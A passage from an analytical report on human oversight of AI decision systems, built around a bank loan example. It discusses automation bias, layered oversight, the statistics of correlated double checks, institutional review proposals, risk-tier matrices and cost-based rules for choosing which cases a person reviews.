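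*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* connects this problem to an "irony of automation" that Bainbridge described in 1983, in which operators become less prepared to step in as a system becomes more capable. As they move from doing the work to watching it, they lose both skill and situation awareness (a grasp of what is happening and what it means). Some developers who oversee coding agents show similar habits, such as treating an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do or assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests.

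The paper argues from other people's research, including developers' own accounts, and reports no experiment of its own. It makes a good case that long use weakens oversight, but it does not establish how much or how fast, so an organisation could not use it to calculate how many hours an officer can review files before her miss rate doubles.

### What has helped

Warnings tied to individual cases have some of the best evidence, because researchers tested them in a randomised trial. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice on three of the cases contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a traffic light with an accuracy rating derived from three other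 language models. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The size of the benefit is therefore uncertain, and the trial cannot separate the effects of the general accuracy figure and the traffic light. A traffic light also fails if the other models make the same mistake as the first, as three models trained on the same faulty income data might.

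Explanations have a mixed record of helping people catch an AI's mistakes, and they can also make those mistakes more persuasive. In the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only its diagnosis. But GPT-4 was somewhat more accurate in the step-by-step format, and the advantage was not significant in cases where it was equally right or wrong in all formats. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased recommendations made clinicians less accurate and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

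Asking overseers to judge before they see the AI's output is a plausible remedy with modest support. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) reports that physicians were more susceptible to wrong suggestions that appeared early. But the physicians in the CORA study all recorded their own answer first, and still gave up a right one in 35% of the cases where CORA was wrong. *AI Consilium* describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues that used AI as either a first or a second opinion. Both arrangements improved diagnoses compared with conventional resources, but the trial did not show that the collaboration was better than the AI alone.

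General training alone seems insufficient. The physicians in Pakistan still followed planted errors after twenty hours of it. The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether training reduced the damage. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) describes the benefits of both training and confidence scores as inconsistent.

The main argument for giving overseers feedback is that practitioners want it. Participants in the hiring and lending study complained that they never learned whether their decisions or the AI's had been right. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases, but the experiment did not test this. Feedback in lending is also incomplete, because a lender learns within months or years whether an approved borrower repays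 but never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

Evidence on workload is also indirect. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more to an AI system when its output is harder to verify, which suggests that time and easy access to documents should help. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends rotating overseers and training them to recognise fatigue. None of the experiments above varied the number of files per overseer, so they give no basis for choosing ten minutes a file over five.

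Dividing the work has the clearest link to synergy. *AutoAnalysis* found more synergy when people and AI handled different parts of a task (p = 0.031), although other differences between the studies it compared could explain this. The result fits the older finding that combinations do best when the person is the stronger partner. At the bank, the system could assess payment history while an officer judges information the system lacks, such as a letter confirming that an applicant starts a better-paid job next month.

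## What a second layer of oversight adds

If a bank's loan officers miss 30% of the wrong scores they review, the bank could have a second officer reread every file, or have someone else look at different evidence, such as refusal rates across thousands of applicants. Gaube and colleagues divide oversight by the type of evidence examined, and argue that effective oversight often needs at least three layers, which they call real-time, systemic and compliance. One of their worked examples is a hospital whose radiologists use an AI system to find bleeding and other urgent problems in head scans.

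### Three layers in a radiology department

| Layer | Who acts | On what information | How fast | With what powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Radiologists reporting on the scans | The system's flags and confidence scores for one patient, the scan itself, earlier scans, clinical context | Continuously, as they work | Override or ignore the output, correct the report, get a second opinion, alert other teams |
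| Systemic | Senior radiologists, safety and quality teams, system designers | Alert rates, clusters of overrides, incident reports and IT tickets across many patients | Weekly or monthly, and after incidents or updates | Have the model retrained, redesign alerts, change protocols or training, restrict or suspend the system |
| Compliance | Compliance officers, regulators, accreditation bodies | Audit findings, reports of harm, negligence claims, information from the other layers | At periodic audits and after serious incidents | Order retraining, restrict use, impose sanctions, withdraw certification |

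The radiologist can protect the patient whose scan she is reading but can't repair the model. A regulator can withdraw the system's certification, though probably too late to help that patient. Loan officers, the risk team and compliance staff fill the corresponding roles at the bank.

In Gaube and colleagues' general definition, compliance staff monitor in real time, but their radiology case uses periodic audits instead. The audits seem more realistic, because a single scan rarely shows whether a hospital is using a system as approved.

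### How a warning travels

In the radiology case, one of the system's known weaknesses is scans taken after surgery. Suppose it flags bleeding in a patient who had brain surgery last week, but the radiologist sees only the expected after-effects. She overrides the flag and corrects the report. This protects the patient, but other patients benefit only if she also logs the disagreement.

At the monthly review, a clinical safety officer finds that most overrides concern patients who have had surgery and considers how much unnecessary treatment the false alarms could cause. The department's governance committee can then limit the system to other patients. The clinical lead can suspend it for the affected uses and report the fault to the vendor. If the fault has harmed patients, or the hospital has used the system outside its approved purpose, compliance officers and regulators can order retraining.

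Information also has to flow back to the people using the system. If nobody tells the radiologists that the system no longer covers patients who have had surgery, they may be reassured when it doesn't flag one of these patients. In Gaube and colleagues' air traffic control case, the design, safety and legal teams tell controllers about changes in procedure. A software change often has to run in simulation for several weeks without an incident before controllers use it.

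### A second reader is not a second layer

A second officer who reads the same file on the same screen has another chance to catch the same errors, but a risk analyst can catch different ones. The fault in the bank's system makes it wrongly refuse 100 self-employed applicants a month, and a second officer could easily agree with each refusal because it may look reasonable on its own. If 1,000 of the bank's 10,000 applicants are self-employed and it normally refuses 400 of them, the fault raises their refusal rate from 40% to 50% but raises the overall rate by only one percentage point. An analyst who breaks refusals down by type of employment should notice the extra 100, because chance alone would typically move the number of self-employed refusals by about 15 a month.

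The same analyst would almost certainly miss a single mortgage application on which the system dropped a zero from the income, because that error barely changes any average. Only someone who reads the file is likely to find it.

The value of a second reader depends on whether both readers miss the same errors. If each misses a share p of the wrong scores, and r is the correlation between their misses, the probability that both miss a wrong score is:

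p² + r × p × (1 − p)

The term p² is the probability that both readers miss the same wrong score if their misses are unrelated, and the rest is the extra overlap due to correlation. With p = 0.3, both readers miss the same 9% of wrong scores if r = 0 and the same 19.5% if r = 0.5. If r = 1, they miss the same 30%, so the second reader catches no errors that the first missed.

If 500 of the bank's 10,000 monthly scores are wrong and one officer reviews each file, the officers miss 150 errors in total. Adding a second officer per file reduces that to 45 if the two officers' misses are unrelated, or to about 98 if their misses are correlated at r = 0.5. The second reading takes about 1,670 hours either way, so catching each additional error takes about 16 hours in the first case and 32 in the second.

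A second officer also adds false alarms. Suppose each officer wrongly objects to 10% of correct scores, and their mistakes are unrelated. If one objection is enough to stop a decision, the pair stops 19% of correct decisions. If the bank requires both to object, false alarms fall to 1%, but the pair lets through 51% of the wrong scores.

Laux (2023) argues in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* that the two people required by the EU AI Act's rule for biometric identification are almost always too few to gain accuracy by pooling their judgements. A rule meant to make oversight more competent should therefore add a third. The arithmetic supports this, since three readers whose errors are unrelated and who decide by majority miss 21.6% of wrong scores and stop only 2.8% of correct decisions. Both rates are lower than a single reader's, but three readers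 cost three times as much.

### Why two people miss the same error

Pfeiffer, Zimmermann and Schwappach (2020), in *What are we doing when we double check?*, list several reasons two people checking a medicine may both miss a mistake. The same noise or confusing label can mislead both, and both may see what they expect. Each may rely on the other's check, and a junior colleague may not dare to correct a senior one.

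Most of these have an equivalent at the bank. Two officers may look at screens that omit the same income figure. Both may have been trained to treat irregular income as a warning sign, or have come to trust a system that is usually right. If the second officer can see that a colleague has already approved the loan, she has less reason to check it carefully.

For calculations, Pfeiffer and colleagues propose that the second person work out the answer before seeing the first person's. At the bank, the second officer would work out what the applicant can repay before seeing the score or her colleague's decision. A comparison of two documents is harder to check independently, because the checker has to read one first, and that shapes what she expects to find in the other.

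### Evidence from hospitals

For decades, children's hospitals around the world have had two nurses check medicines. The nurses check a colleague's work, not an AI system's output, so the results of these checks are only a rough guide to AI oversight.

*Is independent double checking superior to single checking* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 82 nurses gave simulated doses with planted errors. Single checks detected 66.3% of the errors, and independent checks by two nurses detected 77.7%. If the two nurses' misses had been unrelated, they would have detected about 89%. Under the formula above, the results imply a correlation of about 0.49 between the two nurses' misses.

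That figure probably combines two effects. The nurses may have overlooked the same errors, and each may have checked less carefully because a colleague was also checking. Psychologists call this second effect social loafing, and the researchers found evidence of it, particularly among nurses with less than five years' experience. These nurses detected 73% of errors in single checks and 67% in double checks. The difference is not statistically significant, but correlation alone could not produce it, since two people who miss the same errors do no worse together than one does alone. More experienced nurses improved from 63.2% to 82.5%, which implies a correlation of only about 0.17.

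On real wards, nurses rarely check each other's work independently. *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020) reports on 298 nurses observed at a children's hospital, where 3,563 of the observed doses required a double check. Only 36 of those doses (1%) received an independent check. For 92.5%, one nurse shared information that could influence the other. The required checks were not significantly associated with fewer errors, and each double check took 6.4 minutes on average.

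Where double checks were optional, nurses made fewer errors on the doses they chose to double-check. They may check more thoughtfully when they see a reason to, or careful nurses may choose to double-check more often.

The wider evidence is limited. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2019) found 13 studies, three of good quality. Only one of those three linked double checking to fewer errors, and none of the 13 examined whether it reduced harm to patients. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* (Schwappach, Taxis and Pfeiffer, 2018) cites an older comparison with 2.12 errors per 1,000 doses under double checking and 2.98 under single checking. The comparison's own authors questioned whether that difference was clinically relevant.

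Some researchers would end the requirement to double-check medicines. *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, a Hospital + Healthcare article by researchers who ran a trial of double checking, cites an evaluation of dropping mandatory double checks for high-risk medicines. Errors, length of stay and deaths in hospital did not increase among 4,417 children over 40 months.

ECRI's *Independent double checks worth the effort if used judiciously and properly* takes the opposite view, and its evidence suggests instructions matter a great deal. In one simulation it lists, a second nurse with a checklist detected 15% of wrong-patient errors, and 80% when the checklist also prompted her to verify the patient's identity. But Pfeiffer and colleagues note that in the same research, a question meant to prompt critical thinking did not help nurses find errors in clinical decisions. They suggest that people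 find it hard to switch between comparing details and judging whether a decision makes sense. At the bank, an officer who has just compared forty payslips with the incomes on her screen may find it hard to judge whether a loan is affordable, so the bank could separate the two tasks.

Doctors may benefit more from a second opinion. 2 Minute Medicine's *Systematic crosschecking between emergency physicians may decrease adverse events* summarises a randomised trial in which cross-checks between two emergency physicians significantly reduced adverse events. Most of the reduction was in near misses, so the effect on harm is less clear.

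### When each overseer relies on the other

Overseers with different jobs can still rely on each other. In Gaube and colleagues' hiring case, an AI system scores recorded job interviews. Poor sound makes its transcripts less accurate, especially for applicants whose first language is not English, which can lower their scores. A hiring manager looks for such problems in individual interviews, a technician monitors benchmarks across groups, and compliance officers assess whether reported problems amount to unfairness.

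In this case, Gaube and colleagues found the risk mentioned earlier, that two overseers would each leave a problem to the other. They identified this weak point in the design by filling in a template, not by observing staff, so they did not measure how often it leads to errors.

All overseers in the case also intervene at their own discretion. A bank could instead define when each layer must act. For example, an officer might have to report every score based on a misread income, and the risk team might have to investigate whenever a group's refusal rate rises by five percentage points.

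### Green and Laux on institutional oversight

Green has a more basic objection to relying on front-line overseers. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022), a review of 41 policy documents, argues that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies expect. The policies also shift responsibility from those who choose a system to those who operate it. After a false facial recognition match led to the wrongful arrest of a Black man in Detroit, the companies behind the system and the city's police chief blamed the investigators. More careful investigators might have prevented the arrest, but the investigators had not chosen the system, which the chief himself had admitted was wrong 96% of the time.

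Green proposes institutional oversight in two stages. A government agency that wants to use an algorithm would first have to show in a written report that the decision is suitable for an algorithm, that the algorithm is trustworthy enough for the stakes, and that people can actually oversee it. The evidence would come from experiments, starting with laypeople and moving on to practitioners. The agency would also need a monitoring plan, such as tracking overrides for racial disparities. The public or a democratically accountable body would then approve or reject the proposal, though some uses would be prohibited no matter how accurate the algorithm was.

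The second layer is useful because it requires an institution to prove that its human oversight works. A bank that followed the first stage would have to show before launch that its officers catch enough planted errors, rather than simply promise that they would review the scores. The democratic stage fits a private bank less well, though its board could play a similar part. Green has considerable evidence that individual oversight fails but much less that institutional review would succeed, and a city council can also approve a bad system.

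Laux distinguishes first-degree overseers, whose judgement shapes the initial decision, from second-degree overseers, such as auditors and appeal bodies, who can only correct it afterwards. In Laux's account, both may lack competence or have bad incentives. An auditor, for example, may go easy on a developer in the hope of further work.

Laux's answer comes from democratic theory, which holds that institutions earn trust partly by building in distrust, as elections and independent courts do. It consists of six principles:

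- Organisations justify their oversight, preferably by testing how well overseers perform.
- Auditors rotate, so that they depend less on any one client.
- Groups make decisions, so that one person's bad motives matter less.
- No oversight institution has unlimited powers, and others with similar expertise can check it.
- People affected by a decision can appeal or go to court.
- Organisations publish how their oversight works and how well it performs.

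Laux writes mainly about the public sector and argues for the effects of these principles without testing them experimentally. The principles should improve incentives wherever they apply, but their effect on competence is less certain. Rotation may even reduce competence, because each new auditor has to learn the system from scratch. Laux also sees a limit to Green's demand for evidence, because people disagree about fairness, which makes it harder for an organisation to test whether overseers protect it than whether they prevent injuries.

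### What higher layers inherit

Unlike the officers, a risk analyst at the bank does not have to judge 42 files a day, and she can see patterns that no single file contains. But she depends on records that other people and systems produce. Gaube and colleagues list possible failures of the systemic layer in their radiology case, such as incomplete logs, missing clinical detail and averages that hide important errors. At the compliance layer, they add late reports and data that staff cannot trace across systems.

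Random misses by officers barely affect the analyst's work. If officers overlook 70 of the 100 wrongly refused self-employed applicants but report the other 30, she can still notice 30 reports about the same group. Misses are much more harmful when officers share the same blind spot. If the scores have taught all of them to distrust irregular income, they report none of these refusals, and an analyst who relies on their reports has nothing to investigate.

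Counting overrides can also mislead the analyst. Suppose 5% of scores are wrong, and officers override 60% of the wrong scores and 10% of the correct ones. That makes 125 overrides per 1,000 files. If tiredness cuts those rates to 20% and 2%, the count falls to 29, and she may conclude that the system has improved. Signatures can mislead her too. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* cautions that a documented double check is not necessarily independent or attentive.

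How well a higher layer catches problems that lower layers missed depends on where it gets its information. In the hiring case, compliance officers assess problems that others have reported, so they may never hear of one that both the manager and the technician missed. In the air traffic control case, the system logs every action by controllers, including their voice communications, and investigators can replay incidents, so they can find a problem that no controller reported. But even a complete log can contain errors. If the bank's system misreads an applicant's income and stores the wrong figure, the officer, the analyst and the compliance team will all work from that figure.

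The bank therefore needs evidence from a source other than the system or the officers. It could check a random sample of refusals against the original bank statements, or use complaints from applicants. Laux gives the example of Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals about content decisions on Facebook and Instagram. In 2022 the Board decided to restore a post that Meta's partly automated system had removed. But a refused applicant may never learn that the bank misread her income, while a Facebook user can see that a post is gone.

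## Setting the amount of oversight by a system's risk level

A bank with forty AI systems cannot afford trained officers, a risk analyst and independent checks for every one. To decide which systems need all three, organisations usually sort them into risk tiers. Each tier groups systems or uses by possible harm and has its own oversight measures. To build the tiers, an organisation chooses the factors that make a system risky, rates each system on them, combines the ratings into a risk level and attaches measures to each level. The last step is the hardest, because an organisation can know how much harm a system could do without knowing whether an officer could prevent it.

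### Singapore's matrix

In January 2019, Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC) published an early official guide to setting oversight by risk level, the voluntary *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework*. It is built around a two-by-two matrix of the probability and severity of harm to an individual. An organisation places its system in the matrix and then chooses one of three forms of oversight. A person may have to give the command for each decision (human-in-the-loop), may adjust the system while it runs (human-over-the-loop), or may have no way to override it (human-out-of-the-loop).

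The guide matches cells to forms of oversight in only one example, an online shop that wants to recommend food products automatically. A bad recommendation does little harm because customers decide for themselves what to buy, so the shop needs no human involvement, whether bad recommendations are rare or common. The guide doesn't specify a form of oversight for a bank whose system causes rare but severe harm.

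The second edition of PDPC's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020) added a footnote listing further factors: the nature of the harm, whether it is reversible, whether people can seek redress, and whether human involvement is feasible. It gives high-speed financial trading as an example where it is not feasible for a person to approve each decision.

Companies that used the guide often relied on such extra factors. The ride-hailing company Grab makes more than 5,000 trip allocations a minute. If each took a person ten seconds to check, Grab would need over 800 people checking at any moment. Since a poor allocation rarely endangers anyone, Grab chose human-out-of-the-loop. Suade Labs, which sells regulatory software to financial institutions, chose human-in-the-loop because interpreting its results takes expert knowledge and a mistake could be costly. According to Computer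 Weekly, DBS Bank consulted the matrix for its anti-money-laundering model and chose human-over-the-loop.

### Influence and consequence

*AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) goes further and attaches a form of oversight to every level of risk. It treats risk as a property of using a system for a particular decision, not of the system itself. Its risk matrix, adapted from a 2018 engineering standard for computer models of medical devices, has two axes. The first, model influence, is how much weight the system's output carries relative to other evidence. The second, decision consequence, is the possible impact of a wrong decision, judged by the severity of the harm, its probability, and the chance of detecting the error before it does harm.

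| | Low consequence | Medium consequence | High consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High influence** | Medium | Medium-high | High |
| **Medium influence** | Low-medium | Medium | Medium-high |
| **Low influence** | Low | Low-medium | Medium |

Kandikatla and Radeljić prescribe human-in-command oversight for the highest risk level, in which the system only supports a human decision. "Medium to medium-high" risk calls for human-in-the-loop oversight, in which a person approves outputs before anyone acts on them. "Low- to medium-risk" uses need only human-on-the-loop oversight, in which the system runs by itself under supervision. Medium risk therefore falls into two bands, and it is the most common result in the matrix, filling three of the nine cells.

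They work through three cases:

| Use | Influence | Consequence | Risk | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approving bank loans | High | High | High | In-command |
| Predicting which students will struggle or drop out | High | Medium | Medium-high | In-the-loop |
| Scheduling patients' appointments | Medium | Low | Low-medium | On-the-loop |

A wrong loan decision can cost the bank money, bring penalties and break fair-lending rules. A wrong prediction about a student can demotivate or stigmatise them, so counsellors or teachers discuss the prediction with the student before acting. They may learn of a personal problem that explains a drop in grades. A scheduling error causes a delay or a missed appointment, so staff let the system run and step in when something looks odd.

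The scheduling case shows how easily a rating can shift. Kandikatla and Radeljić rate the system's influence as medium because it makes no safety-critical decisions, but that is a reason to rate the *consequence* low. By their definition, a system that books appointments largely by itself has high influence, which would make the risk medium, the level with two prescriptions.

### What the loan officer actually does

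More seriously, the loan case contradicts Kandikatla and Radeljić's general discussion, where they write that credit approvals typically require in-the-loop review. The case assigns these approvals to in-command oversight, yet its loan officer reviews the system's recommendation, considers circumstances such as a recent job change, and approves or overrides it. Elsewhere, Kandikatla and Radeljić call this approval of each decision human-in-the-loop.

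With in-command oversight, the human also controls when and how the bank uses the system, and can pause it if systemic bias appears. The levels might therefore be cumulative, with in-command meaning approval plus authority over the system. This reading makes the paper more consistent, but it defines the top level by a power that every level needs. For example, a clinic should also be able to switch off a scheduling system that keeps double-booking patients.

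The power to approve loans and the power to stop the system also suit different people, because a loan officer reviewing individual files rarely sees systemic bias, and a risk manager has no time to approve each loan. So a bank that labels its loan system "human-in-command" still has to decide who holds each power.

The rating can also depend on the oversight it is supposed to determine. If officers in practice treat the score as one factor among several, its influence drops from high to medium, and the risk drops from high to medium-high. The bank might then relax its oversight, which would make the score more influential and raise the risk again.

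The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank, rates AI by factors that can create the same circularity. Its draft guidelines for financial institutions, announced in a release carried by Mondo Visione, use impact, complexity and reliance. In earlier MAS recommendations described in Mondaq's *Managing Artificial Intelligence*, reliance already includes the system's autonomy and human involvement.

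A bank can avoid the circularity by rating each use twice, once for inherent risk (the risk before any safeguards) and once for residual risk (the risk that remains after them). It can choose its oversight based on the inherent risk, then use the residual risk to judge whether that oversight is enough. Mondaq's *Navigating AI Risk Management in Financial Institutions in Singapore* reports that the MAS guidelines cover both kinds of risk. MAS issued the guidelines on 7 October 2026, and they take effect a year later, according to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026).

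During the consultation, ASIFMA (2026), a trade association of about 150 financial firms, objected to using complexity as a primary driver of the rating. It argued that risk comes from how a firm uses AI, how much the firm relies on it and what the impact could be. This is largely right, since a simple formula that decides mortgages by itself can do far more harm than a large language model that drafts newsletters. Complexity matters more for choosing the oversight, because officers will find it harder to work out why a complex model's score is wrong.

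### Does higher risk call for more human involvement?

Both frameworks rely on an argument that sounds almost too obvious to state:

1. The more harm a system can do, the more protection people need from it.
2. Human involvement protects people, and more involvement protects them more.
3. The forms of oversight can be ranked from less to more human involvement.
4. So the riskier the system, the higher its oversight should rank.

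The claim that greater harm calls for more protection is the easiest to accept. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) connects it to a principle from safety regulation, that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". An organisation keeps reducing a risk until the burden of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. If the remaining risk is intolerable, it does not use the system. But this principle doesn't specifically require more human oversight, because a better data check could reduce risk as much as another officer. It is also hard to apply to discrimination or loss of privacy, for which, as Teichmann notes, the EU AI Act sets no numeric threshold.

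Human involvement does not protect people when a danger develops faster than anyone can react. Kandikatla and Radeljić write that collision avoidance in autonomous vehicles requires human confirmation or strict human authority. But confirmation would make this high-risk function more dangerous, because a car at 100 km/h covers about 28 metres in the second a driver might need to confirm that it should brake.

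One reply is that people can still set limits in advance, as with the braking system's sensitivity. Finance has begun to do something similar for AI agents that act too fast for practical human oversight. Xinhua's *Singapore unveils safeguards framework for AI agents in finance* (2026) describes checkpoints that verify an agent's proposed action before it is executed, to help keep the agent within predefined mandates and risk limits. With this reply, the argument holds only if "more involvement" can mean more work on the limits, and Kandikatla and Radeljić's three-form mapping has no separate category for such work.

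Another option is to slow the system down. A car cannot delay braking, but a payment agent can often wait an hour for approval. When an organisation says its system is too fast for human review, it is worth asking whether the task requires that speed or the organisation just prefers it.

People can also make decisions worse, as in several of the experiments described earlier. The ordinary officer in the earlier example caught 30 of 50 wrong scores but wrongly objected to 95 correct ones. If each objection reverses a decision, her review reduces harm only if

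30 × (harm from a wrong score) > 95 × (harm from a needless reversal).

For her review to reduce harm overall, a wrong score therefore has to do more than about 3.2 times as much harm as a needless reversal. Suppose that for overdrafts a wrong score does €300 of harm and a needless reversal does €100. Her review then prevents €9,000 of harm and causes €9,500, a net loss of €500. For mortgages, suppose both harms are a hundred times larger, at €30,000 and €10,000. The same review then causes a net loss of €50,000, a hundred times the loss for overdrafts.

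Higher stakes strengthen the case for human review when they raise the harm from wrong scores more than the harm from needless reversals. If a wrong mortgage score did €100,000 of harm and a needless reversal still did €10,000, the reviewer would prevent about €2 million more harm than she caused. The bank cannot tell from a risk level alone whether the harm from wrong scores rises more.

Supporters of the argument can answer that high stakes justify better review as well as more of it. The bank could give an officer more time for each mortgage, or send her objections to a colleague before acting on them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests showing people a range instead of a single figure, and requiring them to give a reason whether they agree or disagree with the system. It also recommends auditing a sample of agreements for rubber-stamping. Singapore's *Model AI Governance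 Framework for Agentic AI* (IMDA, 2026) recommends monitoring how often people override a system and how quickly they respond. These measures are sensible, but the bank would still have to test whether its officers now prevent more harm than they cause.

Kandikatla and Radeljić also give a reason for human involvement that does not depend on accuracy. They argue that decisions in fields such as healthcare and criminal justice involve ethical complexity, accountability and human dignity that algorithms may not fully capture. Some people would rather have a person decide their case even if a machine were slightly more accurate. This is a serious reason to involve people, but it supports involvement in which the person has real authority and enough time.

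### The missing scale

How the forms of oversight rank is also open to dispute. PDPC's *Responsible AI Made Easy for Organisations* (2020), a short visual guide, places human-out-of-the-loop and human-over-the-loop on a scale from low to high human involvement. But Baum and Laux treat approving an output and being able to correct it as different in kind, not degree, and argue that effective supervision may protect people better than perfunctory approval.

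Suppose one bank has officers approve every loan, spending one minute on each file, while another has an analyst who tracks refusal rates by group and can suspend the system within the hour. The first bank has more human involvement, measured by signatures or hours, but neither has more oversight overall, because officers and analysts catch different errors.

A defender of tiers can keep them without the single scale. Each tier would then be a package of measures, and a higher tier would add measures or strengthen existing ones. For example, a bank could respond to higher risk by adding a committee that can suspend score-based lending, like the governance committee in Gaube and colleagues' radiology example, without asking officers for more signatures.

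Some comparisons still work within a package. Ten minutes of review per file is more than one minute, and checking refusal rates weekly is more monitoring than checking them yearly. But the bank cannot use a matrix to decide whether nine extra minutes per file are worth more than 51 extra checks a year.

### Coarse categories and reversed rankings

Even a bank that solved these problems would have to rate its systems correctly, and risk matrices are a crude way to do it. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, examined their mathematical properties and found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction (for example, less than 10%) of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. Very different risks can receive the same rating, as a bad car loan and a ruinous mortgage may if "high severity" starts at €5,000 of harm.

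A matrix can also rank risks in the wrong order. Suppose the bank calls a probability of harm high from 5% and a severity high from €5,000:

| | Probability of harm | Severity | Cell | Expected harm per application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer loans | 6% (high) | €6,000 (high) | High, high | €360 |
| Mortgages | 4% (low) | €20,000 (high) | Low, high | €800 |

The risk matrix puts consumer loans in its highest-risk cell, although mortgages carry more than twice the expected harm. This kind of reversal is a particular risk when frequent harms tend to be small and rare ones large, as is common in lending. Cox found that a matrix can then lead to decisions that are worse than random.

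The matrix of Kandikatla and Radeljić has a related weakness. It in effect adds the ratings for influence and consequence, but risk is not the sum of the two. If low counts as 1, medium as 2 and high as 3, each risk level in the matrix corresponds exactly to a sum, so that 2 is low, 4 is medium and 6 is high. A fully automatic system that picks the background colour of the bank's newsletter has high influence and almost no possible consequence, yet the matrix rates it as medium risk, the same as a system with a small influence on decisions that could ruin someone.

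The ratings also depend on who gives them. Cox notes that different users may give opposite ratings to the same risk. A review of oil-industry papers, summarised by the Society of Petroleum Engineers, lists "centering bias", people's tendency to avoid the extreme categories, among the known faults of matrices. In Kandikatla and Radeljić's matrix, this bias would push systems towards the medium category, where the prescribed oversight is least clear.

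Julian Talbot (2018), who writes on risk management, defends risk matrices. He accepts that they can mislead when inexperienced or biased people use them, but values them for focusing decision-makers on the biggest risks and for prompting discussion, which is sometimes more useful than the rating itself. These benefits are a good reason to use a matrix when lenders, lawyers and engineers meet to compare their views of a new system, but a much weaker reason to let the resulting rating decide whether thousands of applicants get a human review.

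*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) observes that people favour risk matrices when they have little or no data. A bank has years of records on defaults and complaints, so it can often estimate expected harm directly. It still needs judgement for harms missing from the records, such as the effect of a wrong refusal on someone who never complained.

### Reversibility, detectability and the number of people affected

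Some factors, such as reversibility, are more useful for choosing the form of oversight than for raising or lowering a score. Later review may be enough if the bank can fully undo a mistake, but if it cannot, as when an applicant loses a house because of a wrong refusal, someone or something has to stop the mistake before it takes effect.

Guidance on AI agents already uses reversibility in this way. IMDA recommends human approval at significant checkpoints, such as high-stakes or irreversible actions, and considers it impractical at scale to continuously oversee everything an agent does. In one of its examples, an agent works alone but needs approval to delete a database or make a payment above a set amount. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) lists reversibility alongside a field's tolerance for error and the agent's access to sensitive data.

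Detectability is trickier. Kandikatla and Radeljić give a system a higher risk rating if its errors are hard to detect, and a higher rating in their scheme leads to human approval. But an approver is least useful when she cannot see the error, for example when the system has misread an income and her screen shows only the wrong figure. The bank should still be more concerned about errors that are hard to detect, but it would do better to make them visible, for instance by showing the payslip next to the figure, or to test the system on files where the bank knows the right answer.

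A matrix that rates harm to one individual can overlook how many people are affected. Suppose a bank's AI systems get 1% of decisions wrong on both 10,000 overdrafts and 100 mortgages, and each error does €200 of harm for an overdraft and €20,000 for a mortgage. The errors harm 100 overdraft customers and one mortgage customer. The total harm is €20,000 in both cases, but the matrix would rank mortgages far above overdrafts. The bank has good reason to read the mortgage files closely, since one error could change a person's life. For overdrafts, checking statistics by group would probably protect more people than reading files, because the 100 small errors may share a cause.

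Some harms arise only from the combined effect of many decisions. PDPC gives the example of a stock-recommendation algorithm with so many users that, by following it, they all trade in the same direction and make the market more volatile. Each recommendation might look reasonable to the person approving it. Preventing the harm would require either a person monitoring the combined trades or a limit on how many customers receive the same advice at once.

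## Deciding which individual cases a person reviews

A risk tier sets how much oversight the bank's loan system gets overall, but officers still need to know which of this month's 10,000 applications to review. Case routing is the rule that sends some outputs to a person and lets the rest take effect automatically. A crude version uses one visible feature, such as loan size, and sends every loan above €50,000 to an officer. A better version compares the likely savings from reviewing a particular file with the cost of the review.

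### The basic rule

The comparison needs four quantities:

- C, the cost of a wrong decision
- c, the cost of a review
- a, the probability that the system alone gets this case wrong
- h, the probability that the decision is still wrong after a review

If the decision takes effect automatically, the bank can expect to lose a × C. If an officer reviews it, the bank pays c and can still expect to lose h × C. Review is worthwhile when c + h × C is less than a × C, which rearranges to:

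a − h > c/C

Suppose a wrong loan decision costs €5,000 and a ten-minute review costs €20. The threshold is 20/5,000, so an officer should review a file if her review lowers the chance of an error by more than 0.4 percentage points.

| Application | a | h | Expected saving | Worth €20? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady salary, long credit history | 0.5% | 0.3% | €10 | No |
| Recent change of job | 3% | 1% | €100 | Yes |
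| Badly scanned payslip, officer sees only the system's reading of it | 10% | 10% | €0 | No |

The badly scanned payslip is the riskiest of the three files, and a bank that routed files by the system's uncertainty alone would send it to an officer first. Her review would not help if she saw only the scan. If the bank shows her the original payslip and h drops to 2%, her review saves €400.

The rule also explains how an officer can be harmful on average and still useful. The ordinary officer in the earlier example objected to 60% of wrong scores and 10% of correct ones, and made the bank less accurate when she reviewed everything. For her, h is 0.4a + 0.1(1 − a), so her review is worth €20 only if a is above roughly 15%. The bank should show her the doubtful files and keep her away from the rest. (This assumes that she judges doubtful files as well as easy ones, which is generous.)

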